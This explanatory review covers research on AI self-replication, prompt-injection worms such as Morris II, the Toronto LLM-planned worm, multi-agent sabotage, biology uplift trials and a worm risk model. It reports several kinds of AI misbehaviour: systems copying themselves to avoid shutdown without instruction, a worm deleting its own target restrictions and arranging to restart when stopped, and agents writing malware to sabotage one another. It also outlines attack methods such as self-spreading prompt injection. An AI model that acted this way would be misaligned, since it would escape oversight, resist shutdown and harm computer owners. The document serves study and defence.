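| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
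| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |

*The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters.*

The success rates leave out runs in which the model refused the task. This is reasonable for measuring ability, and someone who deliberately released an open-weight model could first train it not to refuse. But in a worm that nobody controlled, any copy that refused would stop spreading. If refusals count as failures, Qwen3.5-122B's rate falls from 19% to 7% and GPT-5.4's from 33% to 15%.

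The commercial models, Claude and GPT, had no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B instead of themselves, using files the researchers had put on the starting machine. Claude Opus 4.6's 81% is therefore the rate at which it could break into a prepared server and set up a Qwen model. To really escape, Claude would also have to steal its own files from Anthropic and find hardware that could run them.

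Palisade's public simulator extrapolates the measured success rates and copying times to an unlimited supply of targets. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that in this scenario Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, which the researchers describe as an upper limit. If every copy attacked one new machine per round and succeeded 81% of the time, the population would grow by a factor of 1.81 each round and pass 13,000 after 16 rounds. At Qwen3.5-122B's 19% success rate, one copy would become about 16 over the same number of rounds. Since the copies that Opus installed were Qwen models, a real chain would probably be much closer to the lower figure.

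Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could make more copies. On servers that Qwen3.5-122B had taken over, they used the copies to attack a second machine and then a third, each with a different flaw. The success rate was 9% on the second machine and 6% on the third, so the paper gives this model's range as 6–19%.

In another demonstration, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no further help. This shows that a model can complete a chain of copies unassisted, but doesn't establish that it can do so reliably. If each step had a 33% chance of success, the model's measured rate, all three would succeed about 4% of the time.

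The largest weakness is that the researchers had prepared the targets. Each had one flaw that was fairly easy to exploit, and none had the monitoring and other defences that a company would normally use. Login details were also easier to reach than on most real servers. The target also needed expensive chips and space for up to about 119 gigabytes of model files. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines on the internet would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but they did not test this step.

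### Fifteen TV boxes and eight imitation ones

If a model needs a server with expensive chips, it can copy itself to relatively few places. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study of whether a model could use cheap household devices instead. The study included several experiments, though some news coverage made them sound like one.

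To test the hardware, researchers in one experiment bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each. They split Google's Gemma 4, a model with 26 billion parameters, across the boxes because no single box had enough memory for all of it. Together the boxes ran the model at 0.39 tokens per second, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, the researchers set up the boxes themselves, and the model didn't break into them or copy itself to them.

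The other main experiment also tested spreading, but on eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). The models had to find the other machines, copy the worm to them and get a model running on each. Of the open-weight models tested, only GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole process. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other.

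This test was easier than Palisade's in one important way, because the machines required no login, so Zhou and Freeman treat the results as an upper bound. GLM-5.2 installed a separate model with 8 billion parameters, not a copy of itself. Critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) object that the controlling model ran elsewhere.

That objection is important because the researchers warn that such a worm would have no central point where anyone could shut it off. The tested version apparently did have one, since stopping GLM-5.2 would have stopped the spread. Neither experiment had a model that could manage the whole process and ran on the cheap devices it was spreading to.

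Smaller models could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to do all of them in sequence. A model with 9 billion parameters got another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. When small models left notes for later copies, success at this kind of setup rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. An ordinary worm, by contrast, normally can't adapt to a device its author never considered.

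Zhou and Freeman forecast that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer would match GLM-5.2 in the simplified test by the end of 2026, if they kept improving at their historical rate. Small models that could spread by copying their own weights might be possible soon afterwards. The forecast covers only performance in a test where the targets were left open to attack, so it could come true without any such worm appearing on real devices.

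By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a test that confirmed or refuted it. Palisade's May results make it more plausible, since Qwen3.6-27B is below the size limit and had already copied itself through a chain of machines. But those machines had the powerful chips that models normally run on. The results don't show that a model can run on a TV box, and even if it can, the box may be too slow for the copy to do much.

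Even smaller models would fit more easily, but they may not be capable enough. In an informal trial described in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) ran a model with 1 billion parameters on a cheap home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, the same amount as each TV box, and the model tried to switch on a garage light that didn't exist.

### Survival is the least tested part

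RepliBench tested some of the skills needed for survival, one of the areas where models did worst. The Fudan team told some systems to avoid being shut down and reported cases in which they succeeded. The team also observed cases in which a system learned during an unrelated task that people planned to shut it down, and copied itself without being told to. These cases are more worrying than copying on instruction. Still, escaping one shutdown in a container is much easier than surviving for weeks while people search for every copy.

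*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a newer test with some resistance, in which an automated process periodically shuts down services to free up computing resources. This is a useful step, but the process follows a routine, whereas a security team would change its methods as it learned how the system behaved.

Palisade's researchers ended their international chain after it had reached three new machines, while the last copy was still running. Nobody had tried to stop it. The researchers argue that copying could outpace defenders, because each copy takes 30 to 60 minutes and companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. That comparison is probably too pessimistic for these worms, because many intruders try to avoid notice, while a model sending 119 gigabytes to an ordinary office server is conspicuous. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers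 are routine at organisations that work with AI, which are also the most likely to have suitable chips.

Household devices have weaker security and less supervision, but a worm would spread through them slowly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, reports that each copy would probably take a day or more. She compares the threat with Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) that infected more than two million machines, mostly TV boxes. A network that large would have only about as much computing power as 40 high-end AI chips. Internet providers could look for large files moving between devices that don't normally communicate, and quarantine the affected customers.

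### Planted flaws and the trend

Outside experts mostly accepted that Palisade's models had done what the researchers reported, but questioned how much it meant. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, who compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and said the outcome might look far less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports similar doubts about the planted flaws and the amount of network traffic. Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant, told the site that criminals who use agents to speed up familiar attacks were a more realistic near-term concern than a model roaming the internet.

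Anthropic's study drew harsher criticism from Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system. He pointed out that the researchers' own software had launched the worm, that they had told it to spread and that the targets required no login. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote, and even then it "failed to demonstrate the headline." His criticism is fair if applied to the idea that self-replicating household AI already exists, which Zhou and Freeman also deny. It is less convincing against their forecast, which depends on how fast small models improve.

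None of these studies documents a model that has spread by itself outside a laboratory and kept going. Palisade's researchers argue that the trend matters more than the current limits. On the same test, the scores of Anthropic's models rose from 6% to 81% in about nine months, and those of OpenAI's models from 0% to 33% in about seven. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, warned that people were rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who described the system to Live Science as "a worm with a planner attached", agreed that the trajectory was new.

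The improvement is far too large to be chance, and nearly all of it came after the break-in, in moving the files and getting the model to run. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but produced a working copy in only two. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of the 36 runs it didn't refuse and produced 29 working copies. The targets were so easy that even the older model always got in, so the trend can't show whether newer models are better at breaking into well-defended machines.

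Other evidence suggests that they are. For example, Halstead and Righetti found that AI systems can exploit flaws in real software. A better test would use targets that the older models usually fail to break into, and would allow defenders to respond.

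## Laboratory worms driven by language models

In 2012, Yampolskiy described a hypothetical "artificially intelligent virus". Since 2024, researchers have built several prototypes that come closer to it and kept them in laboratories. Some spread from one AI application to another as pieces of text. One, from the University of Toronto, breaks into computers as WannaCry did, but works out a different attack for each machine.

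### A message that copies itself

An AI email assistant reads incoming mail and drafts replies, often after searching old messages. Its language model receives its instructions and the email as one stream of text, and it can mistake part of the email for an instruction. Planting instructions in text that a model will read is called prompt injection.

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, used prompt injection to make an email spread by itself. The email contained instructions that led an AI assistant to do something harmful and to include the same instructions in mail it sent. The recipient's assistant then did the same, without anyone having to click on anything. In the researchers' tests, the email made assistants send spam and leak personal data. The researchers named the worm Morris II, after the Morris worm of 1988.

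The researchers also built a filter to stop the worm. In their tests, it caught every copy, including versions unlike those it was designed around, and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages. At that rate, someone who receives 200 emails a day would get about three false alarms. While such worms remain rare, nearly every alarm would be false. An attacker who knew how the filter worked might write a message that got past it.

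### Spreading between applications and between computers

Morris II spreads only through applications that read text from strangers and then send text to other applications. It doesn't break into a computer or install a program, so the developers of an email assistant could stop it by changing how the assistant treats incoming mail, even if the computers involved have other security flaws. A person wrote the worm's message in advance, and the language model only follows the instructions in it.

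By contrast, a worm that breaks into computers can do anything its access allows, including things unrelated to AI.

Agents make this distinction less clear, because an agent that obeys a malicious message can run commands as well as write text. Nassi, Schneier and Brodt (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, describe demonstrations in which a planted instruction led an agent to install ordinary malware. They use "promptware" for attacks that start with prompt injection and then proceed in stages, as malware does. Two of the three self-spreading examples they collected completed five stages, more than was typical of other kinds of promptware.

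The email experiment also used simplified assistants in an artificial setting. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes a later worm that spread between agents on an unmodified version of OpenClaw, a platform that people use to run AI agents. The researchers used a test installation, so the result is evidence about real software but not about how widely the worm would spread among real users.

### The Toronto worm

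In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe a worm they built that uses a language model to plan its attacks. Each copy looks for other machines on the network, chooses one, gathers information about it and has the model propose a way in. If an attempt fails, the model receives the result and can propose something else. Once a copy has full control of a machine, it installs another copy there, which starts looking for its own targets.

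Most computers can't run a capable language model, so the worm is designed to run its model on captured machines with powerful graphics chips (GPUs). Copies on weaker machines send their queries to the GPU machines. This lets the worm attack devices such as printers and cameras.

The researchers used an open-weight model from 2025 that was small enough to run on a single high-end chip, and they did not retrain it. Earlier evaluators had dismissed models of this size as too weak for serious hacking. Guan and colleagues think the models mainly lacked specialised knowledge and lost track of long tasks. They wrote software that supplied reference material, kept notes and made the model abandon approaches that kept failing. They withheld the model's name and much of the software's design, so outsiders can't easily check how much of the result came from the model and how much from the software.

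The test network imitated a company's and had 33 virtual machines, including Linux servers, Windows machines and smart devices. The researchers gave every machine at least one weakness, either a published software flaw or a setup mistake such as an unchanged default password. They then started a single copy of the worm, left it alone for seven days, and repeated the experiment 15 times.

| What the worm did | Machines, average per run | Share of the 33 |
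|---|---|---|
| Correctly identified the weakness | 31.3 | 95% |
| Took full control | 23.1 | 70% |
| Installed a working copy of itself | 20.4 | 62% |

The paper mistakenly gives the middle figure as 73.8% of the network. That percentage is the share of correctly identified weaknesses that the worm exploited (23.1 divided by 31.3).

The longest chain of copies in a run had 5.1 generations on average. Two of the 15 runs reached seven.

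Individual attacks failed often. The worm correctly identified the weakness in 82% of attempts but gained full control in only 44%. Two-thirds of the failures at that stage came from faulty attack code or badly configured tools, after the model had chosen a suitable approach. When the worm did take a machine, it installed a copy 88% of the time. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, puts the success rate of a complete attack at about 37%. (Jack Clark, who writes the newsletter, is a co-founder of Anthropic.)

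A worm that succeeds in 37% of its attempts can improve its odds by retrying. With three independent attempts, it would succeed at least once about 75% of the time. Attempts on the same machine aren't fully independent, since some machines are harder to compromise than others, but different copies of the worm did retry the difficult ones and sometimes succeeded.

The 88% was measured after the researchers gave the model ready-made tools for installing copies, because it had made so many errors when it tried unaided. The model still had to deal with whatever went wrong. In Palisade's study, by contrast, most attempts by older models failed at installation.

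### Why one patch doesn't stop it

Unlike earlier worms, the Toronto worm doesn't carry a fixed set of exploits. If an administrator fixes one flaw everywhere, the worm can no longer infect machines that had no other weakness, but it still spreads through the rest. According to the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device*, some of the weaknesses come from human error, such as weak passwords, and no software update can fix those.

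Three of the 33 machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm took full control of these machines in 41 of 67 attempts (61%). The test network had no internet connection, so the worm used public information that the researchers had stored for it. Fortune's *A new AI powered computer worm* (2026) incorrectly reports that it read the latest security notices online in real time. The experiment shows that the model could use new information it was given. That is harder than finding the information, though the model might still struggle to find the right notice among thousands.

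The worm didn't discover any flaws that weren't already public, so an owner who fixed every known weakness on a machine would have defeated this version. The headline of Page (2026), *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, is true of a single patch but not of patching in general. In practice, though, few organisations fix everything. WannaCry and NotPetya both did their damage months after a patch was available.

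Defenders can stop a worm without securing every machine, so Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto team, put it too strongly when he said in The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer 'worms' with AI* (2026), "You have to have a perfectly secure system to defend against this". A worm dies out if each copy makes, on average, fewer than one further copy before someone removes it. Defenders can achieve this by making vulnerable machines scarce enough or by removing copies quickly enough.

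Every machine on the network in the Toronto experiment had a weakness, so the experiment can't show how rare vulnerable machines must be to stop the worm from spreading. If only one machine in twenty had a weakness, the worm would spend most of its time on targets it couldn't break into.

### A model that no company can switch off

No company can cut off an open-weight model that runs on a stolen computer. Safety training might still lead the model to refuse, but Guan and colleagues note that someone who controls the computer can get around this. That claim follows from what an open-weight model is, whatever the test conditions. The experiment shows that a freely available model is good enough to drive a worm.

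Others can still act against a worm that the model's maker can't reach. The owner of a captured machine can disconnect it, and a cloud company can shut down a machine it rents out.

Guan and colleagues argue that this wouldn't be enough, because captured machines across the network would share the work of running the model, leaving no central point for defenders to attack. The 15 main runs did not test that, because the researchers had 30 GPUs for all of them and put those GPUs in a shared pool outside the test network. Copies of the worm passed their questions back along the chain to the first machine, which passed them to the pool. Disconnecting that first machine would apparently have cut off every copy from the model.

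A separate experiment tested the missing step. Given administrator access to a machine with a suitable chip, the worm installed the model and a copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts (69%). When it could use a model running elsewhere, it installed a copy of itself in 30 of 32. Both halves of the design therefore work reasonably well, but the worm did not supply its own computing power in the main experiments.

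With the shared pool, captured machines added copies of the worm but no real computing power. This could be one reason the number of infected machines at first rose at a roughly steady rate instead of accelerating. A worm that gained computing power as it spread might speed up, but one that started with a single chip might also be slower than in the experiment, as the researchers acknowledge.

Outside the laboratory, the worm would need to find suitable chips. Guan and colleagues estimate that manufacturers shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, most of them with enough memory. But fairly few organisations probably hold most of those chips, whereas 5 of the 33 test machines stood in for computers with such a chip. Zhou and Freeman's forecast about household devices is relevant because better small models would reduce this obstacle.

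The same assumption underlies the researchers' claim that each new infection costs the attacker nothing because the victims supply the computing power. Ordinary worms also spread at almost no cost to the attacker, but tailoring an attack used to take hours of an expert's time. Tailored attacks could now become almost as cheap. Brundage and colleagues made the same argument about personalised scam emails in 2018.

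### Slow, conspicuous and unopposed

The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half of a 33-machine network because each target required hundreds of queries to the model. By comparison, WannaCry spread around the world in a day. Five days is long enough for a competent security team to notice and respond, though Guan and colleagues expect faster chips and more efficient models to make such worms faster.

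The worm also lacked concealment, which the researchers left out on purpose to limit the harm if someone copied their work. It produced recognisable patterns of network traffic and used the same stolen passwords on many machines. The researchers warn that a criminal could ask the model to help with evasion. That may be right, but evasion would be another difficult task for a model that already got much of its attack code wrong. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes the experiment as better evidence of adaptation than of an ability to operate in secret.

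This network had no antivirus software, no active firewall and no system for detecting intruders on individual machines. Every machine could reach every other, which the researchers call a worst case. No one tried to remove the worm during the reported runs.

The closest thing to a test of removing the worm came in a run that the researchers left out of their results. They had accidentally packaged a file of administrator passwords with the worm, which found the passwords, shared them among its copies and spread rapidly. After 80 hours the researchers shut down the copies by hand but missed one, which still had the passwords and soon spread through the network again. The run provides little evidence of how the worm would have done without the passwords, but it illustrates how easily people can miss a copy and why they would need to change any stolen passwords as well as delete the program.

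Without being asked, the worm also edited its own code several times to remove restrictions, including a list of machines it was not supposed to attack, and in two runs it arranged for a copy to restart if someone stopped it. None of this let it out of the test network, because the researchers had put the real barriers in the software that ran the virtual machines, which the worm could not access. They recommend that other laboratories also avoid relying on any safety feature that an agent can edit.

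### Proposed defences and outside doubts

Most of the proposed defences are familiar. Companies can divide a network into segments, so that an infected machine can reach only a few others, and require every user and device to keep proving its identity. They can also remove software they don't need. Guan and colleagues say that even basic segmentation would substantially limit the worm's reach, although they did not test this on a divided network.

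They also suggest that companies use similar AI systems to find weaknesses in their own networks, and automate more of the checking and installing of patches. David Lie, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who reviewed the paper but wasn't part of the team, told The New York Times that more organisations should get the most capable models for this purpose. Finding flaws is only useful if someone fixes them, and defenders, unlike attackers, have to avoid breaking the software that the business relies on.

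Dan Lahav, the chief executive of the AI security company Irregular, doubted that the result would transfer easily to real networks. The Star quotes him as calling AI systems "unpredictable and clumsy" and reports his view that their odd behaviour can set off security defences. The 44% success rate supports his doubt, since more than half of the attempts to take control failed, and some of those failures would raise an alarm on a monitored network. Lahav also expected AI to improve and advised companies to patch as much as they could.

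Trevor Horwitz, the security chief at TrustNet, said in TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* that AI worms are an evolution of known problems, such as automated malware and poorly divided networks, rather than a new category of risk. He is largely right about the defences. He also argued that company networks are messier than a laboratory, with old systems and inconsistent settings. This is less reassuring than he suggests, because old systems tend to have more flaws, and inconsistent settings hinder a worm that can change its method less than one that can't.

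### Agents that attacked each other

The Toronto researchers told their worm to spread. In another study, AI agents wrote malware although their instructions concerned only a routine programming job.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (13 August 2026) describes an experiment with three agents that ran on the same model. Each had to rewrite the same software in a different programming language on a shared machine. Their instructions conflicted, and at the start none knew the others existed. The researchers watched them for up to four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

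With every model tested, the agents soon treated one another's changes as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage one another. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work. Some disguised their malicious code as another agent's. Anthropic describes the results as "increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware".

How the conflict ended depended on the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking out the others or did not end at all. With the newer Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, and in many of these, the agents removed their malicious code and asked for a person to step in. Some of the truces came only after one agent had won by force and then reversed what it had done.

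The study is stronger evidence of what agents will do than of what they can do. Anthropic doesn't describe any of the malware spreading to new computers or installing a copy of a model, so "self-replicating" here may mean only that a program kept making new copies of itself on a shared machine. The agents already had powerful access, so they didn't need to break in. The researchers had also made it impossible for all three to succeed, although they say behaviour they had seen in actual use inspired the experiment.

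Yampolskiy's 2012 definition of hazardous software, which depends on a malicious purpose, doesn't quite cover this malware. These programs had a harmful purpose, but an agent supplied it. The people involved had asked only for software in another language.

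## How much AI adds: a trial with novices and a survey of experts

Laboratory worms show what AI systems can do, but not how much harm AI adds, because some attackers would succeed without it. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 would-be attackers succeed using only a search engine, and 30 out of 1,000 succeed when they also have an AI model. AI is then responsible for 10 of the 30 successes, even if all 30 attackers used it, because the other 20 would have happened anyway. Uplift measures this difference in ability, and Halstead and Righetti call the resulting extra harm "marginal risk".

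How much a new model adds depends on what it is compared with. It adds little if people can already download one that is nearly as good. But if a company compares each model only with the previous one, many small increases can add up to a large one without any single release looking dangerous.

Comparing success rates also misses two effects of AI. It might lead more people to attempt an attack, which a trial can't measure if its organisers ask everyone to try. Defenders can use AI too, so a full account would subtract the attacks it helps them prevent.

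### Eight weeks in a laboratory

AI models began to beat experts on biology tests in early 2025. But according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, it remained unclear whether novices could use them to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this with 153 people in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

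The participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Both groups had already received four hours of training in using AI.

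Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks, three of which formed a core set that models the work of making a virus. The researchers gave them goals and a list of materials, some of which they didn't need, but no instructions. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of success by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it. One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal.

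The trial found no significant difference, but it was not very good at detecting one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

### Signs of a modest benefit

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. The clearest difference was on one of the core tasks, which 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the other group completed. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference on this task was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. This result is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because people may have dropped out of the two groups for different reasons, and because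 testing several tasks makes it more likely that one difference will be significant by chance.

AI users also completed that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

The researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical similar task, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.74 to 2.62. For the whole core set, they estimated a ratio of 1.32. The raw ratio was below 1, but the model also drew on the tasks where AI users had done better. These are probably the trial's best single estimates, but the researchers added the analysis afterwards to deal with the low completion rates, and both intervals include a ratio of 1, which would mean AI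 had no effect.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands

The results look very different for work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that experts also took, novices with AI beat experts without it.

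One explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see the work done. Participants may also have used AI badly. Four in ten of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and Zhang found that models working alone often outperformed the novices they were supposed to help.

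Another explanation is that the advice was wrong. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND later examined the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. It also reports that models from 2026 give more accurate advice.

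How much more newer models will help depends on why the novices failed. Better models should help considerably more if the problem was bad advice, but perhaps only a little if the novices lacked manual skill. Both problems were probably present, and only another trial could show how much difference the improved advice makes.

### What the trial can't settle about newer models

The trial is a poor guide to models released in late 2026. Its participants had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks and used nothing newer than Claude Opus 4.1. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because people are also getting better at using AI and developers can connect models to laboratory tools.

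On the other hand, the trial was easier than a real project in some ways. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and participants did the tasks separately. Someone who completed every task would still not have shown that they could make a weapon.

Developers' own assessments don't supply the missing measurement of uplift. Several companies added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out uplift.

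*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes some of the tests OpenAI has reported for a newer model. (A system card is a developer's account of a model's abilities and risks.) One test asks the model to predict which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Another measures how much of a simulated laboratory project the model can complete alone. These tests may give some indication of how useful the model would be to a trained scientist or an automated laboratory, but they don't compare novices with and without AI.

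Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience offers less protection than people assume, because the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this some support, since about 55% of the internet-only group completed a core task that the researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. That success rate also limits how much AI can add on this task, because even perfect help couldn't make success more than about 1.8 times as likely.

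An increase in ability does not lead to an equal increase in harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, respondents predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. An attacker needs a motive and materials as well as skill, and outbreaks can have causes unrelated to novices using AI.

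### The missing ingredient in a worm

Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, also co-wrote the GovAI study of AI-enabled worms, an attempt to estimate every step between ability and actual harm. The study covers worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data on many computers, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017. Its figures don't apply to worms like the Toronto worm, which can change its methods as it spreads.

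Halstead and Righetti argue that the hardest part of such a worm to make is what they call an elite exploit, which gives an attacker a high level of remote control over a computer, needs no action by the victim, and works against software on more than 10 million machines. They estimate that one costs roughly $100,000 to $1 million to develop.

The history of computer worms gives their argument some support. Individual hackers released many damaging worms before 2005, but better security seems to have put such attacks out of individuals' reach. The two major worms of 2017 appeared within about two months after the National Security Agency's elite exploits leaked.

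But no lone hacker is known to have launched a major worm with the leaked exploits, though thousands of people could have downloaded them. This suggests that the rest of the work is also difficult. Halstead and Righetti reply that patches would have closed the opportunity within about three months, so the episode doesn't show what a lone hacker could do in a year.

### What the 2017 worms cost

The study estimates that NotPetya caused about $10 billion in economic damage (plausible range $3–10 billion) and WannaCry about $1 billion (plausible range $1–4 billion).

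The NotPetya figure relies mainly on a 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues, who added $1.8 billion in losses reported by eight companies outside Ukraine to $7.3 billion in lost revenue among firms further down their supply chains. The total is $9.1 billion in 2017 dollars, or about $12.4 billion in 2026 dollars. It may be too high, because sales that a victim loses can go to a rival. It may also be too low, because it leaves out governments and all Ukrainian companies, although Ukraine had about three-quarters of the infections. A rougher method, starting from a Ukrainian minister's estimate of the damage to the country's economy, gives only $2.6 billion worldwide.

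Halstead and Righetti estimated the global cost of WannaCry by extrapolating from costs of about £6 million in English hospitals to the rest of the health service and then to the world. They have little confidence in the result. Their upper limit of about $4 billion assumes that each of about 230,000 infections cost as much as a NotPetya infection, roughly $17,000.

They think either worm could have done about $100 billion of damage with modest changes. They put the rough upper limit for a future worm at about $150 billion, partly because security has improved.

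### Working through the risk model

The model divides attackers into five classes by their resources. For each class, it multiplies the chance that its members are capable of making a worm by the chance that at least one of them would be willing to release it. Capability itself has two parts, writing an elite exploit and doing everything else. These are the median estimates that Halstead and Righetti give for a year without further improvements in AI:

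| Attacker | Can write the exploit | Can do the rest | At least one is willing | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Individual professional | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | 0.007% |
| Team of 10 experienced hackers | 6% | 33% | 4% | 0.08% |
| Team of 100 state-level hackers | 33% | 100% | 4% | 1.3% |
| Team of 1,000 state-level hackers | 95% | 100% | 3% | 2.9% |

*The last column is the product of the other three.*

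Adding up the last column would count some years twice, because more than one class might attack. The model instead works out the chance that nobody attacks and subtracts it from 1:

*chance of at least one attack = 1 − (1 × 0.99993 × 0.9992 × 0.987 × 0.972) ≈ 4.2%*

If the worm does $10 billion of damage, the expected damage is 4.2% of that, or about $420 million a year. (The study itself uses ranges instead of single numbers.) To find the marginal risk, the researchers repeat the calculation with the capabilities attackers would have with AI's help, then subtract this baseline.

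The table shows why lone hackers are a concern. Nearly all of the baseline risk comes from states, which are capable but mostly unwilling. Many hobbyists and individual professionals would be willing but lack mainly the ability, which AI could give them.

The result depends heavily on a few guesses. It uses a 3% chance that at least one of the most powerful states would be willing to attack, but the median expert in the survey put that chance at 35%. Changing only that number raises the chance of an attack from about 4% to 34% a year. That seems too high, given that there were only two such attacks between 2009 and 2025, or about 13% a year. The 4% may be too low, because it assumes attackers must write their own exploits, and the 2017 attackers used stolen ones.

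The model also doesn't account separately for the number of attackers. The survey suggests there are between 10,000 and 100,000 individual professionals. If 2% of 10,000 people could make a worm, that would be 200 people, and only one would have to release it. But the model treats everyone in a class as equally capable. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that a separate number for attackers would probably have been better.

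### What would change if AI could write the exploits

To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers described an imaginary uplift trial in which, at the end of 2025, the best AI models enable 25% of moderately skilled individual hackers to develop elite exploits with three months of full-time work. By default, the researchers assumed that the models were open-weight and had no safeguards.

In the risk model, this raises the expected damage from the first major worm by roughly $1–10 billion a year. The calculation leaves out any benefit to defenders and any later attacks. The first attack might inspire copycats, but might also frighten people into improving their security.

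Survey respondents also gave direct estimates. There were 21 in the first wave, in July and August 2025, and 17 in the second, in December and January. Most were superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Only four security experts answered in the second wave, so one person's answer could change the expert median considerably.

| Median estimate for 2026 | Without further AI progress | If AI could write the exploits |
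|---|---|---|
| **Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage** | | |
| Experts | about 12% | 41% |
| Superforecasters | about 5% | 15% |
| **Expected damage from all such worms** | | |
| Experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| Superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

*The 12% and 5% follow from the reported increases of 3.5 and 3 times.*

If the hypothetical result were real, the estimated chance of a $10 billion attack would roughly triple, and expected damage would rise roughly three to five times. Someone who thinks the result has a one-in-ten chance of coming true should therefore count only a tenth of the increase towards their overall estimate of the risk.

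Halstead and Righetti find the baseline damage figures implausible because they are about ten times what past attacks suggest. The relative increase may be more reliable, since respondents who exaggerate the danger of worms in general may do so in both estimates. However, nobody can check answers about a hypothetical trial, and respondents could not discuss their reasons with one another.

### Forecasts that soon looked too late

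The survey also asked when AI would reach the level described in the imaginary trial. The study's summary gives median answers of 2031 for experts and 2029 for superforecasters, while a later chapter gives 2032 and 2030. By mid-2026, the researchers thought the forecasts looked conservative.

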